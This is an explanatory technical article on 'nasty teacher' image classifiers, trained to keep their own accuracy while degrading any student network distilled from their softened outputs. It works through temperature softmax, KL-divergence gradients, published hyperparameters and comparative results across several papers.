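# Nasty teacher training and how its misleading outputs harm student models

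## Knowledge distillation and why a model owner might want to block it

A nasty teacher is an image classifier that its owner has trained to label images almost as accurately as an ordinary network, but to mislead a second network that learns by imitating its outputs. The second network ends up less accurate than if it had never imitated anything. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as a defense against copying by knowledge distillation. In distillation, one network, the student, trains to reproduce the class probabilities of another, the teacher. Engineers normally use it for a harmless purpose, to turn a large, slow model into a small one that needs less computation. Distillation works because a teacher's probabilities contain more information than its predicted label alone, and a nasty teacher spoils this extra information.

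### From logits to probabilities

An image classifier takes in an image and computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest one is the network's answer. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all of them, so that the outcomes are positive and add up to one. Distillation uses a version with one extra number, the temperature τ, which divides the logits first:

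p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_i is the logit of class i. At τ = 1 this is plain softmax. A larger τ shrinks the gaps between the logits and makes the probabilities more even. The order of the classes stays the same at every temperature.

In an invented example, a four-class classifier trained in the ordinary way (a normal teacher, from here on) receives a photograph of a cat and computes the logits 8 for cat, 4 for dog, 1 for bird and 0 for truck.

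| Class | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | at τ = 4 | at τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 0.981 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Bird | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.000 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

At temperature 1 the four exponentials are about 2981, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so cat takes nearly the whole sum. At temperature 4 the logits shrink to 2, 1, 0.25 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.28 and 1, and the other three classes get a noticeable share of the probability. Dog now has nearly three times the probability of truck. The network's scores sensibly place this cat closer to dogs than to trucks, a similarity that the label "cat" doesn't include.

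Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their example, a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. Ordinary training only rewards a high probability for the right class, so this ranking of the wrong classes is a side effect. The ranking also varies from image to image. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are reversed. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds a geometric interpretation, that several high probabilities for one image may mean it lies close to the boundary between those classes.

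At temperature 1, it is hard for a student to learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to the less likely classes. Trained networks put almost all the probability on one class, so the others are too small to influence the student's training. Raising the temperature makes them larger.

### The student's loss

A network trains by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its current outputs are. Distillation needs a loss that compares two sets of probabilities, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For teacher probabilities p and student probabilities q it is

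KL(p, q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise. Each class enters in proportion to its teacher probability, so the divergence grows large when the student gives almost nothing to a class with a high teacher probability, and hardly moves when the two disagree about a class that the teacher rates near zero. Swapping p and q generally changes the result.

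The student usually learns from the true labels as well. The loss for these labels is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that class. A student that gives 0.981 to cat has a cross-entropy of 0.019 on the cat photograph.

Ma and colleagues write the student's full loss on one training image as

α · τ_s² · KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) · cross-entropy(student, label)

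and training minimises the sum of this over all images by changing the student's weights, while the teacher's stay fixed. The KL term compares both networks' probabilities at the distillation temperature τ_s. The cross-entropy term uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1, which is also the temperature at which the finished student runs. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student imitates the teacher as against fitting the labels. The 2021 experiments use α = 0.9 by default, so imitation dominates, with τ_s = 4 on the easiest dataset and 20 on the other two.

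The factor τ_s² looks odd but has a simple job. Hinton and colleagues worked out how strongly the imitation term pulls on each student logit z_i when the matching teacher logit is v_i. If the temperature is high compared with the logits, and both sets of logits average zero, the pull is approximately

(z_i − v_i) / (N · τ²)

where N is the number of classes. One factor of 1/τ comes from dividing the logits by τ, and the other from the softened probabilities lying closer together. Without a correction, raising the temperature would therefore quietly switch the imitation term off. Multiplying by τ² keeps the balance between teacher and labels roughly constant. The formula also shows what a student does at high temperature: it copies the teacher's logits, all of them, including those of the wrong classes. At lower temperatures it pays much less attention to logits far below the average.

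(Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities where the 2021 loss has a KL divergence. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so the student trains in the same way under either.)

Comparing two students on the cat photograph shows how much of this loss concerns the wrong classes. The first has exactly the teacher's logits, 8, 4, 1 and 0. The second swaps the logits for dog and bird, giving 8, 1, 4 and 0. Both give cat a probability of 0.981, so their cross-entropy with the label is the same 0.019, and training on labels alone would not favor either arrangement for this image. The KL term is zero for the first student. For the second it is 0.087 at temperature 4, which the factor of 16 raises to 1.39. With α = 0.9, the second student's total loss is about 1.25, against 0.002 for the first, and practically all of the difference comes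 from the order of two wrong classes. At temperature 1, the KL term for the same swap would be only 0.051, about 27 times smaller than 1.39.

The imitation term gives a student a lot of guidance about wrong classes, which helps if the teacher is good. But the labels are the only check on this guidance, and they carry a tenth of the weight in this loss.

### Evidence that the similarities carry knowledge

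A small experiment in the 2015 paper shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's wrong-class probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained only on the labels made 146 errors. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

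They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits, which showed how much particular 2s and 8s resembled a 3. It made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes. Most of its errors came from a single learned offset for the class 3 that was far too low. When the researchers raised the offset, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of the increase that gave the best result on the test set itself, which inflates the 98.6% but does not affect the 87%.

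The best temperature also depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, the student did about equally well at any temperature above 8. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues took this as a strong sign that a very small student is better off ignoring the most negative logits, since it cannot absorb everything in the teacher.

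### What the owner stands to lose

The same property makes a published model easy to copy. Many owners release a model only as a black box, which customers can run as a program or through an online programming interface (API) without seeing its code or weights. Ma and colleagues give two reasons for this. The model may have been expensive to develop, and the owner wants to keep the advantage, or the owner may be legally or ethically barred from sharing the training data. Distillation can still copy a black-box model because a student needs only the teacher's outputs.

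Returning probabilities instead of logits does little to prevent distillation. The logarithm of each probability equals the corresponding logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Anyone with the unrounded temperature-1 probabilities for the cat photograph can take their logarithms, divide by 4 and apply softmax to recover the temperature-4 probabilities of 0.60, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.08.

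Ma and colleagues' conference slides describe two situations. In the first, a competitor has the original training images, as in a contest on a public dataset, and distils from the leading entry's outputs in the standard way. In the second, a user of a commercial API has none of the training images and must clone the model from its inputs and outputs alone. The user does this by data-free distillation, which trains the student on synthetic images.

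The owner's risk depends on whether the person copying the model has labelled data. A competitor with the images and their labels can train a fairly accurate network without any teacher, and distillation adds some accuracy. In the 2021 tests on a 100-class dataset, the small network MobileNetV2 reached 69.12% accuracy from labels alone and 73.11% with a normal teacher. That gain of about four percentage points is close to the largest for any student in the main experiments. The API user has no labelled images, so everything the copy can do comes from the teacher.

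Ma and colleagues point out that watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner later prove a model is theirs, detect copying but do not prevent it. The nasty teacher is meant to act earlier, by making the copy itself worse. Its owner trains it with an objective that pushes its probabilities away from those of a normal teacher. Ma and colleagues compare this with a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with a network so that it fails when a particular pattern appears in its input. Unlike a backdoored network, a nasty teacher should work properly on every input, and the damage should appear in any student distilled from it, whatever the student's design.

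Copying is a current concern for language models in 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting the abilities of American models through distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* reports that Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard development technique. This kind of copying involves collecting a model's written answers and fine-tuning a student on them, the same attack that Jiang (2026) simulates in *DistillGuard*. The work on nasty teachers concerns image classifiers that return a probability for every class, and its results do not automatically transfer to text.

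### The datasets and networks

Ma and colleagues test their method on three datasets of small labelled images. The simplest, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include cat, dog, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. The dataset page *CIFAR 100* lists 20 broader groups of these classes, so an average class shares its group with four others. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of the much larger ImageNet, with 200 classes and somewhat bigger images, according to Galilai Group's *Tiny ImageNet*.

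For comparison, the table also lists the accuracy of random guessing on each dataset and the accuracy that ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, reached on it in the 2021 experiments when trained on labels alone.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size (pixels) | Training images per class | Random guessing | ResNet-18, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 5,000 | 10% | 95.13% |
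| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 500 | 1% | 77.44% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64 | 500 | 0.5% | 58.73% |

The chance accuracies matter because some students of nasty teachers score not far above them. A teacher can also help more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have many more classes than CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many examples of each. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on labels alone already classifies most images correctly and has little left to gain.

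The networks are all convolutional, meaning they slide small learned filters across the image, layer after layer. They differ mainly in size and in how their layers connect.

- The plain CNN is a simple five-layer stack, and serves as a weak student on CIFAR-10.
- A ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, a shortcut that makes deep networks much easier to train; the number in its name counts the layers, and ResNetC-20 and ResNetC-32 are slimmed-down versions for CIFAR-10.
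- ResNeXt-29 is a ResNet whose blocks split their filtering into parallel groups, and it is the most accurate of the normal teachers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.
- MobileNetV2 is a light network designed for phones, which saves computation by filtering each channel of the image data separately and then mixing the channels in a cheap second step.
- ShuffleNetV2 is another light network, which processes only some of the channels in each block and then shuffles them so that information still spreads.

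On CIFAR-10 the teacher is a ResNet-18. On the two harder datasets the teacher is ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-29, and the student is MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 or ResNet-18. Ma and colleagues also test a teacher and student with the same architecture on those two datasets, since earlier work had found that a network can improve by distilling from a trained copy of itself.

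## The training objective, term by term

The training loss for a nasty teacher has two terms. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true labels, which trains the network to classify images correctly. The second measures how far the network's softened probabilities are from those of a normal teacher, and training increases this distance so that the probabilities mislead a student that copies them. Ma and colleagues call the method self-undermining knowledge distillation because the normal teacher is an ordinary version of the same network.

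### The procedure

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the usual way, with cross-entropy alone. This is the normal teacher.
2. Freeze the normal teacher, so that its weights never change again.
3. Set up a second network with the same architecture and its own weights.
4. For each batch of training images, run both networks, compute the loss below, and adjust only the second network's weights to reduce it.
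5. Release the second network, which is the nasty teacher, and keep the normal one private.

The loss on one image is

cross-entropy(nasty, label) − ω · τ_A² · KL(nasty, normal)

The cross-entropy uses the nasty teacher's probabilities at temperature 1. The KL divergence compares the nasty and normal teachers' probabilities at temperature τ_A, and ω is a small positive weight. A student's loss has the same terms, but here the divergence is subtracted, so the nasty teacher lowers its loss by moving its outputs away from the normal teacher's.

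The method uses only the original training images, but it takes two full training runs. In the 2021 experiments, this meant 320 passes through the training set on CIFAR-10 (160 for each network) and 400 on each of the other two datasets. The second run is somewhat slower because every batch must also go through the frozen network. An owner who already has a trained model needs only the second run. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues later proposed a method that skips the second run by directly changing the output logits of any network the owner has already trained.

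### How one output can satisfy both terms

The nasty teacher has to be right while differing from a normal teacher that is also mostly right. It can do both because the cross-entropy and the divergence apply at different temperatures. Suppose a wrong class has a logit 6 below that of the right class. At temperature 1 the right class is about 403 times as probable, so the cross-entropy is close to zero. At temperature 4 the ratio is only 4.5, and at temperature 20 it is 1.35. A wrong class can therefore affect the divergence substantially while barely affecting the cross-entropy.

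With many classes, a network has even more room to give wrong classes substantial probability at high temperature while staying confident in the right class at temperature 1. If a 100-class network gives ten wrong classes logits 8 below that of the right class, and the rest far lower logits, the right class still has a probability of 0.997 at temperature 1. At temperature 20, each of the ten has two-thirds of the probability of the right class.

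In the four-class example, the normal teacher gave the cat photograph the logits 8, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose a nasty teacher gives it 8, −8, −8 and 5.

| Class | Normal logit | Nasty logit | Normal, τ = 1 | Nasty, τ = 1 | Normal, τ = 4 | Nasty, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 8 | 0.981 | 0.953 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Dog | 4 | −8 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Bird | 1 | −8 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
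| Truck | 0 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

At temperature 1, both networks confidently predict "cat", so a user who only wants the label sees no difference. At temperature 4, the nasty teacher assigns nearly a third of the probability to truck, the normal teacher's least likely class, and almost none to dog.

The cross-entropy is 0.019 for the normal output and 0.049 for the nasty one, so the truck peak adds 0.030. The divergence at temperature 4 is zero for the normal output and 0.433 for the nasty one. The total loss also depends on ω. The table gives it for ω = 0.04 and ω = 0.004 because published papers differ on which value applies to CIFAR-10. The table also includes an output that doubles the normal logits.

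| Output | Logits | Cross-entropy | KL(nasty, normal) | Loss at ω = 0.04 | Loss at ω = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as normal | 8, 4, 1, 0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Normal logits doubled | 16, 8, 2, 0 | 0.000 | 0.158 | −0.101 | −0.010 |
| Truck peak | 8, −8, −8, 5 | 0.049 | 0.433 | −0.229 | 0.021 |

At ω = 0.04, the truck peak has clearly the lowest loss of the three. At ω = 0.004, the divergence has so little weight that the truck peak has a slightly higher loss than copying the normal teacher. These two outputs have equal loss at about ω = 0.0042.

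The doubled logits matter because the divergence term measures only distance and ignores which classes resemble each other. A network can therefore increase the divergence by becoming more confident, without misleading a student about dogs and trucks. In this small example, multiplying the normal logits by four gives a loss of −0.280 at ω = 0.04, which is even lower than the truck peak's loss.

This depends on how low the normal teacher's truck logit is. If it were −4 instead of 0, the truck peak would have a loss of about −0.40, and no output with all its probability on cat could have a loss below −0.30. Confident softened outputs are also much harder to produce at temperature 20. To put 0.9 of the softened probability on one class out of 100, a network would need that class's logit to be about 136 above all the others. Ma and colleagues found outputs with several peaks on CIFAR-10, as the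 truck peak would suggest.

### The gradient of each term

Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the slope of each loss term with respect to a logit shows how that term changes the logit. The slope is easier to follow with its sign reversed, as a push that raises the logit when positive and lowers it when negative.

Let s_i be the nasty teacher's probability for class i at temperature 1, q_i its probability at τ_A, and p_i the normal teacher's probability at τ_A. The cross-entropy pushes logit i by

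1 − s_i for the right class, and −s_i for every other class

The cross-entropy term raises the right class's logit, lowers the others, and weakens as the right class's probability approaches 1. It hardly affects a wrong class once that class's probability at temperature 1 has fallen to 0.001.

For the divergence, the first step is to see how the softened probabilities respond to a logit. Raising z_i slightly increases q_i at the rate q_i(1 − q_i)/τ_A and decreases every other q_j at the rate q_i·q_j/τ_A. Inserting these rates into the sum Σ q_j · log(q_j / p_j) gives

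slope of KL(nasty, normal) = (q_i / τ_A) · [log(q_i / p_i) − KL(nasty, normal)]

The loss subtracts the divergence with a factor of ω·τ_A², so the push on logit i is

ω · τ_A · q_i · [log(q_i / p_i) − KL(nasty, normal)]

The divergence is an average of log(q_i / p_i) over the classes, weighted by q_i. This term therefore raises a class's logit if the nasty teacher already exaggerates that class, relative to the normal teacher, by more than the average, and lowers it otherwise. Since q_i also multiplies the whole expression, a class to which the nasty teacher gives almost no probability gets almost no push.

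Exchanging the two arguments changes this. KL(normal, nasty) is the sum of p_j · log(p_j / q_j), where the p_j are fixed, so only the logarithms of the nasty probabilities respond to the logit. Its slope is (q_i − p_i)/τ_A, and the push is

ω · τ_A · (q_i − p_i)

Here a class's logit falls whenever the nasty teacher's probability for that class, q_i, is lower than the normal teacher's, p_i. The logit keeps falling even when q_i is close to zero, because p_i does not shrink along with q_i.

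For the truck-peak output, with τ_A = 4 and ω = 0.04, the pushes are as follows.

| Class | From cross-entropy | From KL(nasty, normal) | From KL(normal, nasty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.047 | −0.035 | +0.011 |
| Dog | 0.000 | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| Bird | 0.000 | −0.005 | −0.015 |
| Truck | −0.047 | +0.046 | +0.037 |

With KL(nasty, normal), the divergence pushes the truck logit up almost exactly as hard as the cross-entropy pushes it down, so the logit is close to equilibrium at this value. At ω = 0.004, the divergence would push ten times less hard, and the cross-entropy would flatten the peak. With KL(normal, nasty), about a third of the total push goes into lowering the dog logit, even though dog already has a softened probability of 0.01.

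### Why the order of the arguments matters

For each image, KL(nasty, normal) is at most the negative logarithm of the smallest probability the normal teacher gives any class, and the nasty teacher reaches this limit by putting all its probability on that class. In the example the limit is −log(0.081), or 2.52, so at ω = 0.04 the loss can't fall below −1.61. Classes to which the nasty teacher gives zero probability add nothing to the sum, so it gets a large divergence by putting probability on classes to which the normal teacher gives little.

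KL(normal, nasty) has no upper limit. Each further one-unit drop in the dog logit adds about 0.035 to the reward, however low the logit already is, and the cross-entropy term does not counteract this because dog is a wrong class. Only the end of training and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keep the logits finite. With the arguments in this order, the KL term mainly rewards the nasty teacher for giving classes almost no probability, especially classes that are likely under the normal teacher, such as dog.

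The difference nearly disappears at high temperature. By the approximation that Hinton and colleagues used for distillation, if the logits are small compared with the temperature and average zero, both orders become

Σ (z_i − v_i)² / (2 · N · τ²)

where z and v are the nasty and normal logits and N is the number of classes. For the truck-peak output at temperature 4, the two orders give 0.433 and 0.685, but at temperature 20 they give 0.053 and 0.054. So the order should matter most on CIFAR-10, where τ_A is 4. At τ_A = 20 the term is close to a reward for squared distance between the two sets of logits, until the nasty logits become large compared with 20.

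Ma and colleagues write KL(nasty, normal) in both their paper and their slides, but their code may compute the reverse. The code uses PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. A contributor to the PyTorch forum explains in *KL loss and log_softmax* that the library's KL function weights the logarithms by the target's probabilities, not the prediction's. In ordinary distillation, the prediction comes from the network being trained. If the script for the nasty teacher does the same, it computes KL(normal, nasty).

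Two later papers, *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (Kundu, Sun and colleagues) and *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022), repeat the formula with the nasty output first. This does not settle which order Ma and colleagues used, because both papers also put the student first in the student's ordinary distillation loss, where Ma and colleagues put the teacher first. In the later papers' notation, the first position may simply hold the network in training. The instructions published with Ma and colleagues' code name the training scripts, train_scratch.py for the normal network and train_nasty.py for the nasty one, but do not mention the order. The order used for the published results is unconfirmed.

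The divergences that Jandial and colleagues report between their nasty and normal teachers do not settle the question either. The values are 0.44 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 14.6 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 10.5 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with no temperature or order given. At temperature 20, KL(nasty, normal) could only reach 14.6 on 100 classes if the normal teacher's logits spanned about 200, which is implausible. The 14.6 was therefore probably computed at a lower temperature or in the other order.

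### The published settings

Ma and colleagues set τ_A to 4 on CIFAR-10 and to 20 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They train every network except the plain CNN by stochastic gradient descent, with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they train for 160 epochs and divide the learning rate by 10 after epochs 80 and 120. On the other two datasets, they train for 200 epochs and divide it by 5 after epochs 60, 120 and 160. They train the plain CNN for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Kundu and colleagues use the same two-stage procedure and schedules for their teachers.

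The published values of ω differ between papers.

| Dataset | τ_A | ω, Ma and colleagues | ω·τ_A² | ω, Jandial and colleagues | ω, Kundu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The product ω·τ_A² multiplies the divergence. It is 31 times larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 if the printed CIFAR-10 value of ω, 0.004, is right, and about 3 times larger if the value is 0.04. Both ratios overstate the difference between the datasets, because the divergence shrinks as the temperature rises. For the truck-peak output, it is eight times smaller at temperature 20 than at temperature 4. The factor τ_A² roughly compensates for this, as it does in a student's loss, so products at different temperatures aren't directly comparable. Within CIFAR-10 the temperature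 is the same, so a product of 0.64 instead of 0.064 does mean a tenfold difference in how strongly the objective pushes the network away from the normal teacher.

The 0.004 is probably a misprint. Both later papers use 0.04 and present their settings as those of the original work, and Jandial and colleagues add that they follow the models and training configurations in the released code. Ma and colleagues also use 0.04, with τ_A = 4, for the ResNet-34 teachers in their data-free experiments. The later results with ω = 0.04 are close to those in the 2021 paper. Jandial and colleagues' plain CNN reached 82.27% accuracy after distillation from a nasty ResNet-18, against 82.46% in the 2021 paper, and Kundu and colleagues' nasty ResNet-18 itself reached 94.67%, against 94.56%. The small example also favors 0.04, although its four classes and invented logits make it weak evidence. The released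 code stores the hyperparameters for each experiment in a configuration file, so the file for the CIFAR-10 teacher would settle the question, but its value is unconfirmed.

### Changing the weight

Ma and colleagues also tried other values of ω, starting at 0 and going up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. They report that nasty teachers lowered student accuracy at every value, and that a larger ω reduced both the students' accuracy and the teacher's own accuracy more. The first finding can only apply to positive values, because at ω = 0 the divergence disappears from the loss and the second network is another normal teacher.

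The range gives another reason to doubt the printed 0.004, since that value lies in the lowest 4% of the CIFAR-10 range, while 0.04 lies near the middle. The chosen CIFAR-100 value of 0.005 is exactly midway through its range.

The cross-entropy gradient on a wrong class becomes small once its logit is far below the right class's, so the divergence term can balance it. In the example, the two terms nearly balance at ω = 0.04 when the truck logit is 3 below the cat logit. A larger ω would move the balance to a smaller gap, which would raise truck's probability in the softened output but reduce the margin for the right answer.

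### Changing the normal network

The frozen network can have a different architecture from the nasty teacher. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained a nasty ResNet-18 against three frozen networks: the plain CNN, another ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-29. The table gives the accuracy of each frozen architecture when trained on labels, the accuracy of the resulting nasty teacher, and how many points each of four students fell below its own baseline.

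| Frozen network | Accuracy, labels only | Nasty ResNet-18 | Plain CNN student | ResNetC-20 student | ResNetC-32 student | ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 86.64% | 93.82% | 9.52 | 3.96 | 2.64 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 94.56% | 4.18 | 4.27 | 3.35 | 1.72 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 95.60% | 94.55% | 3.89 | 4.11 | 3.56 | 1.38 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a weak frozen network may produce a less effective nasty teacher, but that making it stronger soon stops helping, so the teacher's own architecture is a convenient default. The ResNeXt-29 results are within half a point of the ResNet-18 results for every student, which supports the claim about stronger networks.

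With the weak plain CNN as the frozen network, three students lost somewhat less accuracy than with the default, but the plain CNN student lost more than twice as much (9.52 points against 4.18). This may be because a teacher trained to differ from a plain CNN gives the outputs that are hardest for another plain CNN to combine with what it learns from the labels. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it rests on a single result. The nasty teacher itself also lost more accuracy, 1.31 points instead of 0.57.

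The frozen network can itself be a nasty teacher. Jandial and colleagues trained sequences of networks with the same objective, each trained to diverge from the one before. As a defense they used the first or second model in a sequence, which reached 92.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) and 75.44% on CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50). These accuracies are 2.10 and 2.52 points below those of their normal teachers, whereas a single round of training lowered accuracy by 0.81 and 0.56 points.

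### What the teacher loses

The divergence term lowers the probability of the right class and raises that of a wrong one, so the network should lose some accuracy on images it would otherwise have barely got right. The table shows the normal and nasty accuracy of every teacher that Ma and colleagues trained against a network of the same architecture, and the accuracy losses that the two later papers found with those architectures, all in percentage points.

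| Dataset | Teacher | Normal | Nasty | Loss | Loss, Kundu and colleagues | Loss, Jandial and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13 | 94.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 95.42 | 94.54 | 0.88 | 0.49 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44 | 77.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 76.97 | 76.12 | 0.85 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78.12 | 77.14 | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.56 |
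| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 81.85 | 80.26 | 1.59 | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73 | 57.77 | 0.96 | 0.99 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 62.01 | 60.06 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNeXt-29 | 62.81 | 60.21 | 2.60 | – | – |

(For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the 2021 paper prints a loss of 0.79, but its own two accuracies differ by 0.85.)

Ma and colleagues put the nasty teacher's accuracy loss at "less than 1%" in their introduction and at most about 2% in their results, but the measured losses range from 0.02 to 2.60 percentage points. Six of the nine cases are below 1 point, and ResNeXt-29 on Tiny-ImageNet is above 2. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the three papers found losses of 0.56, 0.98 and 1.47 points, so differences of half a point between cases may be due to chance. Kundu and colleagues found no loss for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which supports Ma and colleagues' figure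 of 0.02.

In the 2021 results, stronger teachers lose more accuracy on both of the harder datasets, and these are the teachers an owner would most want to protect. On CIFAR-100, the nasty ResNet-50 reaches 77.14%, slightly less than a normal ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nasty ResNeXt-29 is less accurate than the normal ResNet-50. An owner who chose the larger network for its accuracy loses most or all of that advantage.

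*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on defenses that alter a classifier's answers as it gives them, argues that a defense is no better than releasing a worse model if it takes one point of accuracy from the attacker for each point it takes from the teacher. The same test applies equally well to a defense built in during training. In the main 2021 experiments, every student lost more accuracy than its teacher did, compared with distillation from the normal teacher. The narrowest case was ResNeXt-29 teaching a copy of itself on Tiny-ImageNet, where the student lost 4.68 points and the teacher 2.60. The nasty ResNet-18 with the plain CNN as its frozen network barely passes, since it lost 1.31 points and lowered a ResNet-18 student's accuracy by 1.34.

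## What a nasty teacher's outputs look like

Ma and colleagues plot the probabilities that a normal ResNet-18 and a nasty one give for a handful of CIFAR-10 images, after softmax with temperature. The normal network has a single peak for every image, while the nasty network has a peak at the right class and other high probabilities, called secondary peaks here, at wrong classes. No temperature is given for the plots, but the default on CIFAR-10 is 4.

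Ma and colleagues also suggest that the secondary peaks may be unrelated to how much the classes resemble each other. For example, bird and dog might both have a high probability for the same image. In their conference slides, they call the peaks "sparse" because most wrong classes don't get one.

Two other groups trained their own nasty teachers and describe much the same pattern. Kundu and colleagues plot the outputs of a nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, again without a temperature, and find several non-negligible peaks where the normal teacher has mainly one. Jandial and colleagues report that a few wrong classes score almost as high as the right one and the rest score almost zero. The peaks are few compared with the number of classes. When they trained further networks, each to diverge from the one before, the outputs had more peaks.

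This evidence comes from plots for selected images. None of the three papers counts peaks over a whole test set, so it is unclear what share of images have them or how many a typical image has. The plots by Ma and colleagues and by Kundu and colleagues cover only CIFAR-10. The pattern may be less clear on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the higher training temperature changes what the objective rewards.

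### The same output at different temperatures

Whether a wrong class gets almost as high a probability as the right one depends heavily on the temperature. For example, a normal teacher might give a photograph of a bird the logits 10 for bird, 3 for airplane, 0 for dog and −1 for each of the other seven CIFAR-10 classes, including ship. A nasty teacher might give it 10 for bird, 7 for dog, 6.5 for ship, −2 for airplane and −5 for each of the remaining six. These logits are invented, but they fit the published descriptions.

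| Class | Normal, τ = 4 | Nasty, τ = 1 | Nasty, τ = 4 | Nasty, τ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.587 | 0.926 | 0.481 | 0.123 |
| Airplane | 0.102 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.097 |
| Dog | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.227 | 0.116 |
| Ship | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.200 | 0.115 |
| Each of six others | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.091 |

At temperature 1, the nasty teacher gives dog a twentieth of bird's probability, so a plot would show one tall bar and two very short ones. At temperature 4, dog has nearly half of bird's probability, and the output has the three peaks that a student would learn from. At temperature 50, dog has 94% of bird's probability, but every class has a similar probability and the peaks have nearly disappeared.

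Jandial and colleagues plot one nasty output at temperatures 4 and 50 and find the same change. The low-scoring classes are practically invisible at 4 but visible at 50, as are the differences between them.

### The lost similarity ranking

In the bird example, the normal teacher makes airplane the most likely wrong class, about twice as likely as dog, which is reasonable for a small picture of something with wings against the sky. The nasty teacher makes dog more than nine times as likely as airplane. Its output misleads a student by giving almost no probability to the class that does look like the bird and by making two classes that don't look like it seem similar.

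Changing the temperature can't fix this ranking because it never changes the order of the classes. A high temperature only makes the mistake smaller. At temperature 50, dog is still ahead of airplane, but by a factor of 1.2. The low-scoring classes also keep their order, which is still sensible in the example, with airplane above the other six. Jandial and colleagues rely on these remaining differences in one of their attacks.

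The peaks may not be as unrelated to real similarity as they look in the pictures. Ma and colleagues say only that the peaks "might be" uncorrelated with it, and they give no measurement. CIFAR-100's classes are sorted into 20 broader groups, so a simple test would be to count how often the wrong class a teacher rates most likely is in the same group as the right one, and to compare a normal teacher with a nasty one.

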